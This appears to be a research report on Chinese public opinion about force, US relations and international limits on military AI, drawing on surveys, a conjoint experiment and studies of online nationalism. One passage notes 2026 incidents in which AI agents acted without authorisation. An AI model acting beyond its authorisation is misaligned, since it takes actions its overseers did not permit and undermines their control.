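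Zeller and colleagues see a risk in these answers because people who do not want a major war may still support smaller military actions that could lead to one. Leaders might then find it harder to end a crisis than to begin one. That would constrain leaders who want to back down in a territorial dispute, but an AI agreement need not begin with a confrontation.

### How the war in Ukraine changed opinion

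Aksoy and colleagues tested whether a foreign war could make Chinese citizens more willing to use force. They ran two online survey experiments, with 4,008 people in June 2022 and 3,193 in June 2023. Participants read a short extract from the state news agency Xinhua. The control group read about a Chinese festival, while others read about Russia's invasion of Ukraine, with or without details of the Western response. Everyone then said whether China should rely more on military strength, in foreign policy generally and against Taiwan.

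In 2022, slightly less than half of the control group supported greater use of force on each question. Support was more than eight percentage points higher among people who had read about the invasion. In 2023, about 57% of the control group supported force. Reading about the invasion raised support for force against Taiwan by 8.1 points and support for force in general by 3.9 points, though the smaller increase could have been chance. The two control groups are not fully comparable on Taiwan, because the 2022 question set a three-year deadline for peaceful unification and the 2023 question did not.

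This effect was smaller among people who also read about Western military aid to Ukraine, and their support for force was no longer clearly higher than the control group's. Reading about economic sanctions had a weaker influence, and support for force against Taiwan stayed above the control group's. The festival story may have put the control group in a peaceful mood, which would make the invasion story's effect look larger than it was. Aksoy and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias but argue that it would have to affect more than half of the group to overturn their main findings.

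In the first experiment, about half of the news story's effect on people's views came through moral judgements and the belief that a peaceful settlement was not feasible. Greater confidence in military success explained about 20%. Beliefs about the economic and military costs of force explained less than 5% in either experiment. Liu and Li found less support for aggressive policies among people concerned about the costs of those policies. These findings are compatible, because people who worry about costs can be more dovish even if a short news story does little to change how costly they think a war would be.

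The belief that negotiation is futile matters for any agreement. If news of a distant war can strengthen this belief, the failure of a well-known treaty might too, while evidence that a rival was keeping its promises might weaken it. The Ukraine experiments tested neither possibility.

### Who is hawkish, and why?

Gueorguiev uses "hawkish" to mean pessimistic about cooperation, though the word usually means favouring force or pressure. On his account, people can be hawkish because they doubt that diplomacy will work, even if they don't hate the United States. In his April 2021 survey of about 3,000 internet users, 72% called the relationship with the United States competitive but manageable. About 14% thought the countries were incompatible and destined for conflict, and about as many thought they were compatible. Four in five saw the tension as mainly economic, rather than about security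 or morality.

The most pessimistic people tended to be less satisfied with their government. In the second survey, in autumn 2021, each extra point of satisfaction went with about 0.2 points less hawkishness, both measured on ten-point scales. Gueorguiev reasons that citizens who trust their leaders expect them to negotiate well, and that those who believe China is rising see little need for a confrontation now. If so, the leadership would find it easier to win support for an AI agreement, since its strongest supporters would be the readiest to believe it had made a good deal. But the correlation doesn't show which attitude causes the other, and some respondents may have exaggerated their satisfaction.

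Gueorguiev's evidence about age and sex is weaker. He writes that younger people were more hawkish, but the link with age could be due to chance in both surveys. Men were more hawkish than women in the first survey and less hawkish in the second. He also tested whether quotations from Xi Jinping, such as his claim that the East was rising and the West declining, influenced opinion. They had no measurable effect, perhaps because many respondents already knew them.

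Better-educated people in China may be more willing to use force against Taiwan and also more willing to cooperate elsewhere, so one measure of hawkishness cannot stand in for another. In a 2019 survey, the East Asian Institute (2022) found more support for armed unification among men, the better educated, high earners and party members. The winter survey of 2025–26 found a similar pattern for education: 46% of people who had left school after junior high ruled out force against Taiwan, compared with 34% of those with at least a junior college education. But in the telephone survey, 57% of graduates wanted China to share world leadership, and better-educated respondents in Gueorguiev's second survey were less pessimistic about relations with the United States.

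Green-Riley's *Beyond Nationalism* examines whether hawkish views stem from authoritarian attitudes to society at home, meaning a preference for tradition, obedience and deference to the majority. Her online pilot survey in April and May 2024 included 989 people, who were younger, wealthier, more urban and better educated than the Chinese population as a whole. They rated 20 statements she had adapted from a Western questionnaire, for example by changing a statement about "God's laws" to one about traditional moral codes.

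People with stronger authoritarian attitudes were more likely to support military action abroad and less likely to support international cooperation. Nationalists were also more likely to support military action, but the link was weaker, and they were more in favour of cooperation. Green-Riley describes an earlier study of psychology students in which Chinese respondents with authoritarian attitudes were more likely to support both Chinese intervention in Taiwan and the American war in Iraq. Patriotism can hardly explain their support for the Iraq war, which suggests a more general approval of force.

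Her comparison may still underrate nationalism. She measured it with three statements, such as "I would rather be a citizen of China than of any other country", and many Chinese respondents would probably agree with all of them. A questionnaire with 20 statements can distinguish people more finely, and may predict their other views better for that reason alone. Liu and Li, by contrast, found that nationalism was one of the main drivers of aggressive preferences on Taiwan. The finding that nationalists favour cooperation is more useful here, because it contradicts the common assumption that patriotic citizens would reject an international agreement on principle.

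### Would people who want a strong military oppose arms limits?

None of these survey reports includes a question on whether China should limit its own weapons or admit foreign inspectors. The closest is Gueorguiev's question about whether it was worth listening to arguments for future cooperation on matters such as conflict resolution, trade, climate change and denuclearisation. About 87% of respondents in each survey said it was possibly or definitely worthwhile. But they may have been thinking about trade, and people can be willing to hear an argument without accepting it. The 2024 Carter Center survey touched on arms control only for other countries. It asked how China should respond if South Korea developed nuclear weapons, and 21.9% chose pressing North Korea to give up its own.

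Chinese citizens who are proud of their army might still accept arms limits if the terms didn't make China weaker. Suppose the United States had more military AI systems than China, and both agreed to the same cap. A Chinese citizen who wanted parity might welcome the agreement because it would hold back the stronger side. Someone who expected China to overtake the United States within a few years might object. The optimism in the Tsinghua survey could therefore make limits harder to accept, even though Gueorguiev associates confidence in China's rise with less interest in confrontation.

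*Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy* (2026) reports a survey of 27,250 people in 24 countries, in which respondents commonly supported both nuclear deterrence and nuclear disarmament. Some may want weapons for their own country and disarmament for others, while others may see both as ways to reduce the risk of war. A pattern across 24 countries cannot establish what Chinese citizens would accept, but it shows that asking people whether they support a strong military is a poor substitute for asking whether they support limits on weapons.

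Opinion could also change once a proposal became public. In *Managing the Sino-American Dispute Over Missile Defense*, Zhao (2020) argued that an unusually open debate about nuclear expansion was making the Chinese public more enthusiastic about a stronger nuclear posture. This is an analyst's judgement, not a survey result. If he is right, a public debate about military AI might make people with no firm view on it hawkish.

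Inspections would require people to trust the inspectors as well as accept the limit. Many Chinese citizens believe that the United States wants to contain China, which gives them a reason to suspect American inspectors of spying. In Gueorguiev's first survey, people who saw containment as the motive for Western criticism were less open to cooperation, but only by about 0.05 points on a four-point scale. United Nations inspectors might arouse less suspicion, since 77% of respondents in the telephone survey accepted compromise within that organisation. However, that question did not mention weapons or access to Chinese sites, and people might feel differently if compromise meant opening a military laboratory.

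## What do Chinese citizens think about AI risk and international AI rules?

The most direct evidence of how Chinese citizens would react to limits on AI comes from Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment that two political scientists at Swedish universities ran in December 2025. They had 14,239 people from online panels in seven countries, including 2,036 in China, choose between different kinds of AI rules. Polls about Taiwan, trade or the armed forces are only indirect evidence of how Chinese citizens would react.

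Lundgren and Tallberg first asked how strongly people agreed that AI requires regulation, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). China had the highest average, 5.59, ahead of the United Kingdom (5.54) and the United States (5.40), though its lead over the United Kingdom could be due to chance. Chinese answers also varied less than those in any other country, which suggests that most people agreed but without strong feelings. When the researchers compared people with similar backgrounds and attitudes, Chinese respondents were more likely than British ones to agree at all, but gave lower scores on average.

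Such a general statement is easy to agree with. Some respondents may have been thinking of fraud or fake videos, and the question did not specify who would make the rules or whether they would apply abroad.

### How the experiment worked

The main part of the study was a conjoint experiment in which each person compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals differed in their purpose (people's safety or technological innovation), who wrote them (government authorities or technology firms) and whether they were national or international. For example, one pair consisted of a national safety rule written by governments and an international rule written by companies to promote innovation. Respondents chose the proposal they preferred, then rated each from 1 to 7.

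Someone who picks the first proposal in that pair might care about safety, distrust companies or dislike international rules, and a single choice doesn't show which. But a computer combined the features at random, so over thousands of choices national proposals were no more likely than international ones to be about safety or to come from governments. If people chose national proposals more often, it must have been because they were national. The method also gives respondents some privacy, because they never have to say which feature they liked.

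Lundgren and Tallberg report a marginal mean for each feature, which is the share of proposals with that feature that respondents chose. Suppose respondents made these five choices, which are invented for illustration.

| Choice | Level of proposal 1 | Level of proposal 2 | Proposal chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | National | International | 1 |
| B | International | National | 1 |
| C | National | International | 1 |
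| D | International | International | 2 |
| E | National | National | 1 |

Five of the ten proposals were national, and people chose three of them, so the marginal mean for "national" is 60%. They chose two of the five international proposals, which gives 40%. If the level made no difference, both figures would be 50%.

Marginal means understate how strongly people feel about a feature. In choices D and E, the two proposals were both national or both international, so one had to win and the other had to lose whichever level people preferred. Only choices A, B and C paired a national proposal with an international one, and the national proposal won two of those three, or 67%.

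In the real experiment, the two proposals shared any given feature about three times in seven. If *p* is the share of people who choose the national proposal when the levels differ, the gap between the two marginal means is therefore

(4/7) × (2*p* − 1)

For China the gap was 4.03 percentage points, so *p* is about 53.5%. The table shows the same calculation for each country, using Lundgren and Tallberg's published estimates.

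| Country | Chose safety over innovation | Chose government over firms | Chose international over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 51% | 59% | 46% |
| United States | 65% | 52% | 50% |
| United Kingdom | 69% | 55% | 53% |
| Germany | 68% | 55% | 54% |
| India | 53% | 51% | 55% |
| Brazil | 58% | 48% | 54% |
| South Africa | 62% | 47% | 56% |
| All seven | 61% | 53% | 53% |

### What Chinese respondents preferred

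Chinese respondents cared most about who would write the rules. They preferred government authorities to technology firms by 59% to 41%, the widest margin in the seven countries surveyed. This may also have been the safest answer to give in China, although people in Germany and the United Kingdom leaned towards government authorities too.

Of the seven countries surveyed, China was the only one where people clearly preferred national rules to international ones, by about 53.5% to 46.5%. This preference was weaker than the tendency to choose the first proposal on the screen, which respondents across all seven countries did 55.8% of the time. That tendency could not distort the results, because the computer placed the features at random. The Chinese preference may be somewhat stronger than measured, since 31% of the Chinese sample failed an attention check, and preferences generally became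 slightly stronger when Lundgren and Tallberg excluded people who failed.

Chinese respondents split almost evenly between safety and innovation. The small lead for safety is not statistically significant when the answers are weighted to match the population (p = 0.072), but it is significant when they are unweighted. The size of the lead matters more than its statistical significance. Even at the top of the margin of error, Chinese respondents would have chosen safety only about 52% of the time, compared with 69% in the United Kingdom. An average near 50% could mean that most people were indifferent, or that two groups with strong opposing views cancelled each other out.

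Lundgren and Tallberg combined the three preferences in a model that adds up the effects of a proposal's features to predict how often people would choose it. They estimate that Chinese respondents would choose a national safety rule written by the government in 58% of its comparisons, and a similar rule to promote innovation in 57%. Respondents would still choose an international safety rule written by governments in 54%, but they would not choose any rule written by companies in more than 47%. Chinese respondents would therefore rather have an international agreement between governments than let Chinese companies regulate themselves.

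The ratings also suggest that Chinese respondents did not reject international rules. Across the seven countries, even the less popular features received average ratings above the midpoint of the scale, and Chinese respondents rated every kind of proposal higher than people elsewhere did. Some of that difference probably reflects a habit of giving high scores. Still, a leader who signed an international agreement would be choosing many citizens' second preference rather than something most of the public opposes.

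### Rules for AI in warfare

Across the seven countries, support for international over national rules was strongest for AI in warfare. The gap between the marginal means for international and national proposals was 5.0 points for warfare, compared with 2.2 for the workplace and 1.6 for policing. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people most want common rules where the effects of AI cross borders.

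Chinese respondents instead preferred national rules on military AI. The study's supplement describes this preference as strong but plots the estimate without giving a figure. Americans had no clear preference. Of all the results, the Chinese preference for national rules most supports the view that the Chinese public would resist limits on military AI.

However, the survey concerned military AI. Before making their choices, respondents read about attack drones, automated defences and missile systems that can operate with little or no human oversight. The text mentioned battlefield advantages as well as arms races and the laws of war. It did not cover powerful general-purpose models, which would be the subject of many AI safety commitments, so respondents may think differently about rules for testing those models.

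Lundgren and Tallberg think that people in China and the United States are less willing to accept international rules because their countries lead in AI. They point to similar patterns in opinion on trade and the environment. This is plausible, but it rests on only two countries. People in Germany, India and the United Kingdom favoured international rules even though their countries also rank among the top ten in AI. Chinese respondents may instead trust their own government more than a process that includes foreign ones. They may also expect Western governments to dominate that process. We cannot tell from the experiment which of these explanations is right.

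Lundgren and Tallberg also argue that the major powers' policies differ from what citizens want. For China, they describe a mismatch in the level of regulation and, to some extent, its purpose. But they compare China's policies with the combined preferences of respondents in all seven countries. Chinese respondents favoured national rules and barely favoured safety, so the experiment does not show that the Chinese public is pressing its government for stricter international limits.

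### Do better-off people want different rules?

Lundgren and Tallberg also compared 1,632 people who had a university education, a high income and a professional or managerial job with 6,446 people who had none of these. They call the first group "elite", but they are well-off members of the public, not the officials and scientists who shape China's policy. In the elite group, the gap between safety and innovation was 8.5 points smaller, and the gap between government and company rule-making was 8.6 points larger. The two groups did not clearly differ on international rules.

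This comparison combines all seven countries, and Lundgren and Tallberg do not describe any adjustment for nationality. Well-off graduates were unevenly spread across the countries. In India, 48% of respondents had a high income, compared with 35% in China and 13% in Germany. India and China also had the weakest preferences for safety, and China had the strongest preference for government rules. Some of the difference between "elite" and other respondents may therefore reflect differences between countries.

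If the difference does exist within China, the sample may understate how much the Chinese public values safety. About 46% of the Chinese respondents had a university degree or expected to get one. No weight in China was below 0.75, so these respondents must still have made up at least a third of the weighted sample, far more than their share of Chinese adults.

### What "international" left out

The experiment described international regulation as "rules agreed internationally by many countries". It did not test support for a treaty with the United States or specify whether the United States would be bound by the rules. A Chinese respondent could prefer national rules to a vague global arrangement and still support a deal that placed equal limits on China and the United States. Another might accept global rules in general but object to any agreement with the United States.

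Respondents also weren't told how anyone would check that countries obeyed the rules. "International" rules could mean a joint declaration, an incident channel or inspectors in a Chinese data centre. Some people may have picked national rules because they imagined foreigners demanding access, while those who picked international rules may have been thinking of a conference in Geneva. These answers therefore don't show how many people would accept verification.

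The proposals also didn't mention what China might lose or gain. An agreement might slow Chinese AI companies, or require China to give up a weapon that a rival could still develop in secret. It might also lead the United States to relax its export controls on advanced chips. Such details could easily shift support by more than the seven-point margin by which Chinese respondents preferred national rules. A new conjoint experiment could test them by varying, for example, the inspectors' nationality or whether the United States had accepted the same limits.

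### How threatening does AI seem?

In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people who saw AI as a serious risk were more likely to choose safety. The 2025 survey by the Center for International Security and Strategy gives some idea of how common such fears are in China. Respondents rated 17 security challenges by how much they threatened the country.

| Challenge | High or very high threat | Low or very low threat | Average (1–5) |
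|---|---|---|---|
| US-China strategic competition | 59.7% | 13.0% | 3.60 |
| Technological blockade and decoupling | 43.8% | 23.6% | 3.28 |
| Online misinformation and manipulation of opinion | 42.0% | 25.7% | 3.21 |
| AI in nuclear, chemical and biological fields | 34.4% | 29.2% | 3.05 |
| Uncontrolled general or super AI | 29.5% | 37.6% | 2.86 |
| Nuclear war | 24.6% | 45.1% | 2.66 |

The percentages are probably up to 1.5 percentage points too high because of a calculation error throughout the original table, but correcting them would not change their order.

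Competition with the United States ranked first among perceived threats, and AI escaping human control ranked 13th. Twice as many respondents saw a high threat in the competition as in uncontrolled AI. They worried somewhat more about AI in nuclear, chemical and biological fields, which ranked seventh, and the centre reports that this concern had risen since the year before. Respondents may find it easier to imagine AI making a familiar weapon more dangerous than a machine that nobody can control.

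People may give a threat a low rating because they think it unlikely, even if they believe it would do great damage. This is presumably why nuclear war ranked below uncontrolled AI. Many may feel the same about uncontrolled AI, and their view could change quickly if an accident made it seem more likely. The question also asked about threats to China, so someone who feared for humanity in general, or who expected the danger to come from American laboratories, could have answered in several ways.

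The ranking could help or hinder an agreement with the United States. Citizens who fear the rivalry might welcome a deal that eased it, but those who see it as a struggle for survival might suspect that any American proposal was a trick. Few people seem to see AI as the main issue between the two countries, though. When the centre asked for the most important factor in China-US relations, 51.95% chose economic and trade interests and only 7.65% chose technological competition. Some respondents had just read news about trade, which probably raised the share who chose it.

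### Does optimism about AI mean opposition to limits?

Chinese respondents are among the most enthusiastic in the world about AI. KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a University of Melbourne study of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. In China, 92% accepted or approved of AI, 89% expected it to bring a range of benefits, and only 10% thought its risks outweighed its benefits. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, found similar optimism among students at two leading Beijing universities. People with such high expectations of AI might well resent a treaty that slowed it down.

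But optimism and support for regulation often go together. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, Chinese respondents were the most likely to see AI as an opportunity and also had the highest average support for regulating it. In the KPMG study, 63% of Chinese respondents said AI regulation was required and only 10% thought the risks outweighed the benefits, so at least 53% wanted regulation without thinking AI did more harm than good. Two-thirds were concerned about negative outcomes, and 86% wanted laws and action against AI-generated misinformation.

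This support for regulation does not amount to a demand for new limits. In the same study, 69% called current safeguards sufficient, so at least 32% said both that regulation was required and that existing safeguards were enough. For them, "regulation" may mean what the government already does. Only 49% knew of any AI regulations or policies in China, so at least 20% called the safeguards sufficient without knowing of any. They were probably expressing confidence in the authorities rather than judging particular rules.

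Journalists and analysts often give that confidence as the reason for Chinese optimism. *Zakaj Kitajsko manj skrbi distopija umetne inteligence kot ZDA?*, a Slovenian summary of a CNN report from September 2026, cites a survey by the consultancy Edelman in which 86% of Chinese respondents trusted their government to do what is right, compared with 39% of Americans. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told CNN that Chinese people strongly believe the government would step in if something went badly wrong. Direct questions tend to overstate trust in the Chinese government, so the true gap may be smaller. If this explanation is right, optimistic citizens would probably accept limits that their own government recommended, but would not have the same trust in limits that appeared to come from abroad.

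Su also described technology as a source of national pride. That pride could instead reduce support for limits on Chinese AI, because people might see them as an attempt to hold the country back. Neither the KPMG study nor the conjoint experiment tested this. Researchers could test it by describing the same limit to two groups, as a Chinese proposal to one and an American proposal to the other.

Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, questions the apparent optimism about AI, arguing that fear can look like enthusiasm from outside. Her essay *China's AI optimism isn't what it seems*, first published in Asterisk as *China's Last Bus*, traces this to the reform of state companies in the 1990s. By the end of 1999, more than 24 million state-sector workers had lost their jobs. In one industrial district of Shenyang, half of the 300,000 industrial workers were laid off. In Qian's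 view, people learned from such upheavals that the only permissible response to a change they could not stop was to adapt. A worker who fears losing a job to AI may therefore rush to learn how to use it, and a pollster would count that worker as an enthusiast.

Qian offers a historical interpretation that would be hard to prove with ordinary polls. But some Chinese research does find anxiety behind the enthusiasm. In *Cognition and Empowerment*, Yang and Zhang (2024) reported growing concern among urban residents about AI's possible negative effects, along with widespread "technological anxiety". People who use AI because they feel they must would have less reason to oppose limits on it. But they would probably worry most about their jobs, which an agreement on dangerous AI might do nothing to protect.

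### Did the incidents of 2026 change opinion?

In 2026 OpenAI reported several incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, acted without authorisation. Some American executives and researchers called for slower AI development. Such incidents could plausibly change public opinion. Lundgren and Tallberg expect views on AI rules to shift as people experience AI's effects, and they compare AI with nuclear energy, where accidents have changed people's views.

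CNN's report in September described the Chinese public as relatively unworried about AI. A 22-year-old business student in Beijing said that people should not see AI as something to fear and that the government was "absolutely capable" of managing its risks, according to *Защо Китай не се притеснява от AI апокалипсис?*, a Bulgarian summary. A few interviews cannot show what the country thinks, especially interviews with a foreign broadcaster. The report also cited a Morgan Stanley survey in which 80% of Chinese respondents used AI at least once a week, but people can regularly use a product that worries them.

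Most of the polls are too old to show any effect. The Center for International Security and Strategy finished its survey in September 2025, and Lundgren and Tallberg ran theirs that December. The interviews for the KPMG study took place between November 2024 and January 2025 (GMT8 Press, 2025). A more recent poll by the consultancy Public First covered 15 countries but not China (Chen, 2026, *China's AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows*).

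Old survey results can also be presented as recent. In September 2026 the state news agency Xinhua published *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026), which cited an unnamed "recent survey" in which 69% of Chinese people thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks. *The Chinese are optimistic about AI, no Doomers* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* article from March that attributed the same figure to the KPMG study. If Xinhua was using that study, its evidence of continuing optimism was more than a year and a half old and predated the incidents.

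Even a later poll might be hard to interpret, because the best-known incidents involved an American company. Chinese citizens could conclude that AI is more dangerous than they had thought, which might make them more willing to accept limits on China's own systems. Or they could conclude that American companies are careless and need stricter control, which might lead them to favour an agreement mainly because it would restrain the United States.

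## Are online voices more hawkish than the public, and does the government follow them?

Pollsters need weeks or months to find out how the public reacts to an AI accident or a summit, while angry comments appear on Chinese social media within minutes. Many foreign diplomats therefore follow platforms such as Weibo, which resembles X, for signs of what China will do, as Chubb notes. But netizens, the people who discuss public affairs online, may be more hawkish than other citizens. If officials feel bound by the loudest netizens, a minority could block a commitment that most people would accept.

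### Citizens, netizens and elites in five surveys

Jessica Chen Weiss, a political scientist, compared the three groups using five surveys conducted between 1998 and 2016. *How hawkish is the Chinese public?*, a Cornell University news release (Kelley 2019), describes the samples. Two surveys by a Peking University research centre reached nearly 2,600 urban adults and 358 members of the elite. Another, on maritime disputes, covered 1,413 urban residents, and the Beijing Area Study interviewed people in the capital 11 times. Weiss and Allan Dafoe, then at Yale University, surveyed 5,445 "netizens", meaning internet users, whether or not they posted.

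In *Testimony by Jessica Chen Weiss, Cornell University*, Weiss (2019) told a congressional committee that Chinese attitudes in these surveys were generally hawkish. Majorities favoured more reliance on military strength, higher defence spending and sending troops to reclaim disputed islands. Elites and netizens were especially hawkish. Weiss gave no figure for the gap between netizens and the wider public, and any such figure would be rough because the surveys took place at different times and reached different kinds of people.

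The gap between the public and elites is easier to measure. Carnegie Endowment's *Report on 2012 China-U.S. Security Perceptions Project* (2012) presents two surveys by the same Peking University centre, with samples of 2,597 and 358, so they are almost certainly the ones Weiss used. The elites were government officials, journalists, managers, civilian scholars, and military scholars. In the table, the figures for all elites are averages of these five groups, weighted by group size.

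| View | Public | All elites | Range across elite groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US military presence in East Asia is a major threat | 41% | 62% | 46–75% |
| The United States is the greatest threat to China | 63% | 70% | 55–81% |
| The United States is an enemy | 12% | 13% | 8–27% |
| China can trust the United States | 13% | 19% | 15–26% |

Much of the 21-point gap over American forces arises because many ordinary citizens had no opinion. Only 71% of the public rated the American presence as a major threat, a minor threat or no threat, and 58% of those chose "major threat", which is close to the elite figure. Differences in who gives an opinion may also affect Weiss's finding that younger people are more hawkish, since she found that they were far less likely to answer "don't know".

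Officials stood out from the other elite groups, with three-quarters seeing American forces as a major threat and 27% calling the United States an enemy. But the researchers surveyed only 75 officials and chose them by quota rather than at random. Majorities in all five elite groups considered it very important to build strong relations with the United States, compared with 37% of the public.

In the 2012 public survey, nearly 40% thought China relied too little on its military strength, 30% thought it relied on it about the right amount, and 16% too much. So the majority Weiss described does not appear in every survey. She also told Kelley that support for sending troops would fall by 20 percent if the question made clear there would be a fight. Carnegie Endowment (2013), a sponsor of the 2012 surveys, drew the milder conclusion from them that most respondents were not hawkish towards the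 other country and that the extreme views common on social media belonged to a minority.

### Why online comment is a poor sample of opinion

A small difference in who posts can make a moderate public look hostile online. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 600 of 1,000 internet users would accept a compromise over disputed islands and 400 would not. One in twenty supporters writes one post, for a total of 30. One in ten opponents writes three, for a total of 120. Censors then delete ten of the supporters' posts. Of the 140 posts left, 86% are against the compromise, although 60% of the users would accept it.

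Some evidence suggests that online voices are more hawkish than the public. Gueorguiev surveyed internet users and found them less emotional about the United States than the Chinese internet and media reports suggest. Education may add to the gap. In the 2012 survey, 50% of people with a university education saw American forces as a major threat, compared with 25% of those with no more than a primary school education. Users of a platform popular with graduates would therefore seem more worried about American forces than the public as a whole.

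Commercial pressures also favour provocative content. *China Not Full of Raging Nationalists*, an article by the analyst Peter Mattis in The National Interest, explains that newspapers such as the *Global Times* and portals such as Sina attract readers and revenue by being provocative, whereas China Central Television (CCTV) keeps closely to the party line. The article discusses a survey that Chubb conducted in five cities in March 2013, in which about 60% of respondents got their news about maritime disputes from CCTV. Respondents who relied more on television were more likely to support negotiation and compromise. Those who used online sources were less satisfied with the government's performance, although dissatisfied people may be more likely to look for news online.

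These media habits are now more than a decade old. Schneider argues in *Nationalisms on China's evolving internet* that community sentiments have changed along with the technology, so a pattern from the era of web portals may not hold on video platforms.

Censorship also distorts the range of opinion seen online, because it is harder on dovish comments than on hawkish ones. State media accounts set the tone of a discussion and give users material to repeat. The authorities have people post as if they were ordinary users, sometimes for pay. A foreign reader usually cannot tell these posts from sincere ones, and counting likes or reposts does not help.

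### How the state handles nationalist anger

The government often first decides whether to tell the public about an incident. Many clashes take place at sea or on remote borders, where few citizens would otherwise hear of them. In 2020, after dozens of soldiers died in fighting on the border with India, Beijing tried to limit what the public knew. Three years earlier, it had publicized a dispute in which Indian troops blocked a Chinese road-building project in territory disputed between China and Bhutan. During that 72-day stand-off, the government issued more than 20 official statements, and propaganda outlets warned that the public's patience was running out.

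Once an incident is public, officials can adjust how much public anger they allow. Chubb compares this to a dam with hundreds of sluice gates. To amplify anger, officials can issue a threatening statement, encourage prominent commentators and quietly relax censorship. In May 2012, a month into a stand-off with the Philippines at Scarborough Shoal, suggestive official rhetoric and threatening editorials set off a wave of online calls for war, which then reinforced the threats Chinese diplomats were already making.

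The state can also tolerate nationalists without directing them. Since Tsai Ing-wen won Taiwan's presidency in 2016, activists have organised "expeditions" to post masses of comments on her social media pages and those of celebrities they considered unpatriotic. Officials can end a campaign through censorship and policing, as they did with the anti-Japanese protests of 2005, but this becomes harder once people have moved from writing comments to boycotting companies or gathering in the streets.

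Scholars disagree about how much control this gives the state. Stevens (2025) argues in *Gripped by Fear* that the party directs people's everyday discontent towards foreign enemies and uses its police powers only if this fails. Yue (2021) agrees in *Harnessing the Masses* that the state can mobilise nationalism behind hawkish policies in favourable circumstances, such as a territorial dispute, but finds that blind patriotism and passive loyalty do not fully explain how the public behaves. If Yue is right, the state might find it harder to create and direct anger over an AI agreement than over a disputed island.

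### Protest as a signal

Weiss argues in a book on anti-foreign protests that China can use them to convince a rival of its resolve. Allowing a protest is risky because the crowd may turn against the party, and the larger the protest grows, the harder it is to disperse. Leaders who then make a concession also give the protesters a reason to call them weak. A foreign government that understands these risks has reason to believe China will hold out, and may offer better terms before the situation worsens. If the authorities stop a protest early, they show that they are willing to look unpatriotic to keep a compromise possible.

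She tests this argument on two crises with the United States. In May 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The US government called it an accident. The Chinese government allowed students to march on American diplomatic buildings and provided buses, and crowds threw stones at the embassy in Beijing. President Clinton apologised publicly, and the Chinese authorities ended the protests after several days.

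The second crisis began in April 2001, when an American reconnaissance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on Hainan. This time, the authorities prevented street protests. They released the 24 crew members after 11 days, when Washington sent a letter saying it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the landing. Weiss argues that Beijing's handling of protesters affected American beliefs about its resolve. The 1999 protests made China look less able to give way, while the lack of protests in 2001 suggested that it wanted a settlement.

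The comparison fits her theory, but the crises differed in other ways. A deadly attack on an embassy would probably have provoked more anger than a mid-air collision, whatever the police did. In 2001 China also held an American crew, which gave it leverage without protests.

Under this theory, online anger should be a weaker signal than street protest, because deleting posts is less risky than having police clear a street. Any public reaction to an AI agreement would probably start online, so the other side would have reason to doubt that the reaction limited what China could agree to.

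### How foreigners read Chinese outrage

Chubb tested how such signals affect the people meant to receive them. In 2022 he ran an online experiment that collected 10,852 responses in 11 countries and territories, including Japan, Taiwan, India and Australia. Participants first read about a crisis between China and their own country or territory that both governments were keeping secret. It began with a border clash in India and Kazakhstan, and with a collision between a Chinese ship and one of their own elsewhere. Participants estimated how likely China was to use force, impose economic punishment or back down. They also rated three responses for their own government: sending military reinforcements, seeking a compromise, or standing firm despite economic costs.

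Next, participants learned that Beijing had made the crisis public. Each also read about a threatening official statement, a wave of online calls for war, or mass street protests in China. They then answered the questions again.

The news led 43% of people to think China more resolved and 39% to think it less so. More people lowered than raised their estimate of the chance that China would use force, perhaps because they took the publicity for a bluff. But people became more convinced that China would not back down, especially after reading about street protests. In Vietnam, people tended to dismiss online anger as a bluff but took protests more seriously, as Weiss's theory predicts. Across the region, however, protests did less than official threats or online anger to persuade people that China would escalate.

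Chinese outrage was also slightly more likely to provoke people than to deter them. Nearly 20% became more favourable to sending reinforcements, while 17% became less favourable. Most people (60–65%) did not change their views on how to respond. The experiment had no group that answered twice without reading about the Chinese public, so some of the changes may have come from asking the same questions again.

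People who advise governments take the signal more seriously. In *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation*, Chubb (2024) presented a similar scenario to 799 international affairs experts in nine countries and territories, including the United States. After Beijing went public, they thought China was more likely to use force, impose economic punishment and refuse to back down. But they too became more inclined to approve a military response than to seek compromise. An outburst over AI inspections might therefore convince American negotiators that China could not accept them, but also make Washington less willing to stop demanding them.

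This can also happen outside a survey. After South Korea agreed in 2016 to host an American missile defence system, Beijing used propaganda and social media influencers to stir up anti-Korean feeling, and Chinese consumers boycotted Korean products. In the short term, the campaign angered conservatives in South Korea and strengthened its government's commitment to the system, but Chubb thinks it may have discouraged similar moves later.

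### Do nationalists tie Beijing's hands?

Most respondents to Chubb's five-city survey in China agreed in principle that the government should seek compromise over maritime disputes, and they were more concerned about corruption, inequality, and food and drug safety than about the disputes. The survey took place six months after the largest anti-Japanese protests of 2012, which had made foreign observers worry that the party had produced nationalists who might push it into war. *A Glimpse Into Chinese Nationalism* (The Diplomat, 2014) presents the survey as a test of that fear.

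Of the several policies respondents judged, the two least popular were "send in the troops" and China's official policy of shelving the disputes and developing resources jointly. Most people wanted something more active than the official policy but short of war. Weiss seems to have used the same maritime survey when she described majority support for sending troops. Both accounts can be right if respondents could approve several policies, since sending troops could then have majority support and still rank near the bottom.

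More than 60% considered United Nations arbitration acceptable, but Beijing refused to take part in the case the Philippines brought. The government was less flexible here than the people it claimed to be answering to. The public still seems open to bargaining over these claims. In China Focus' *Geopolitics Guides Chinese Public Assessment of Neighbors* (2026), the most common answer, chosen by 43%, was to support negotiating over the South China Sea if the Philippines reduced its military cooperation with the United States.

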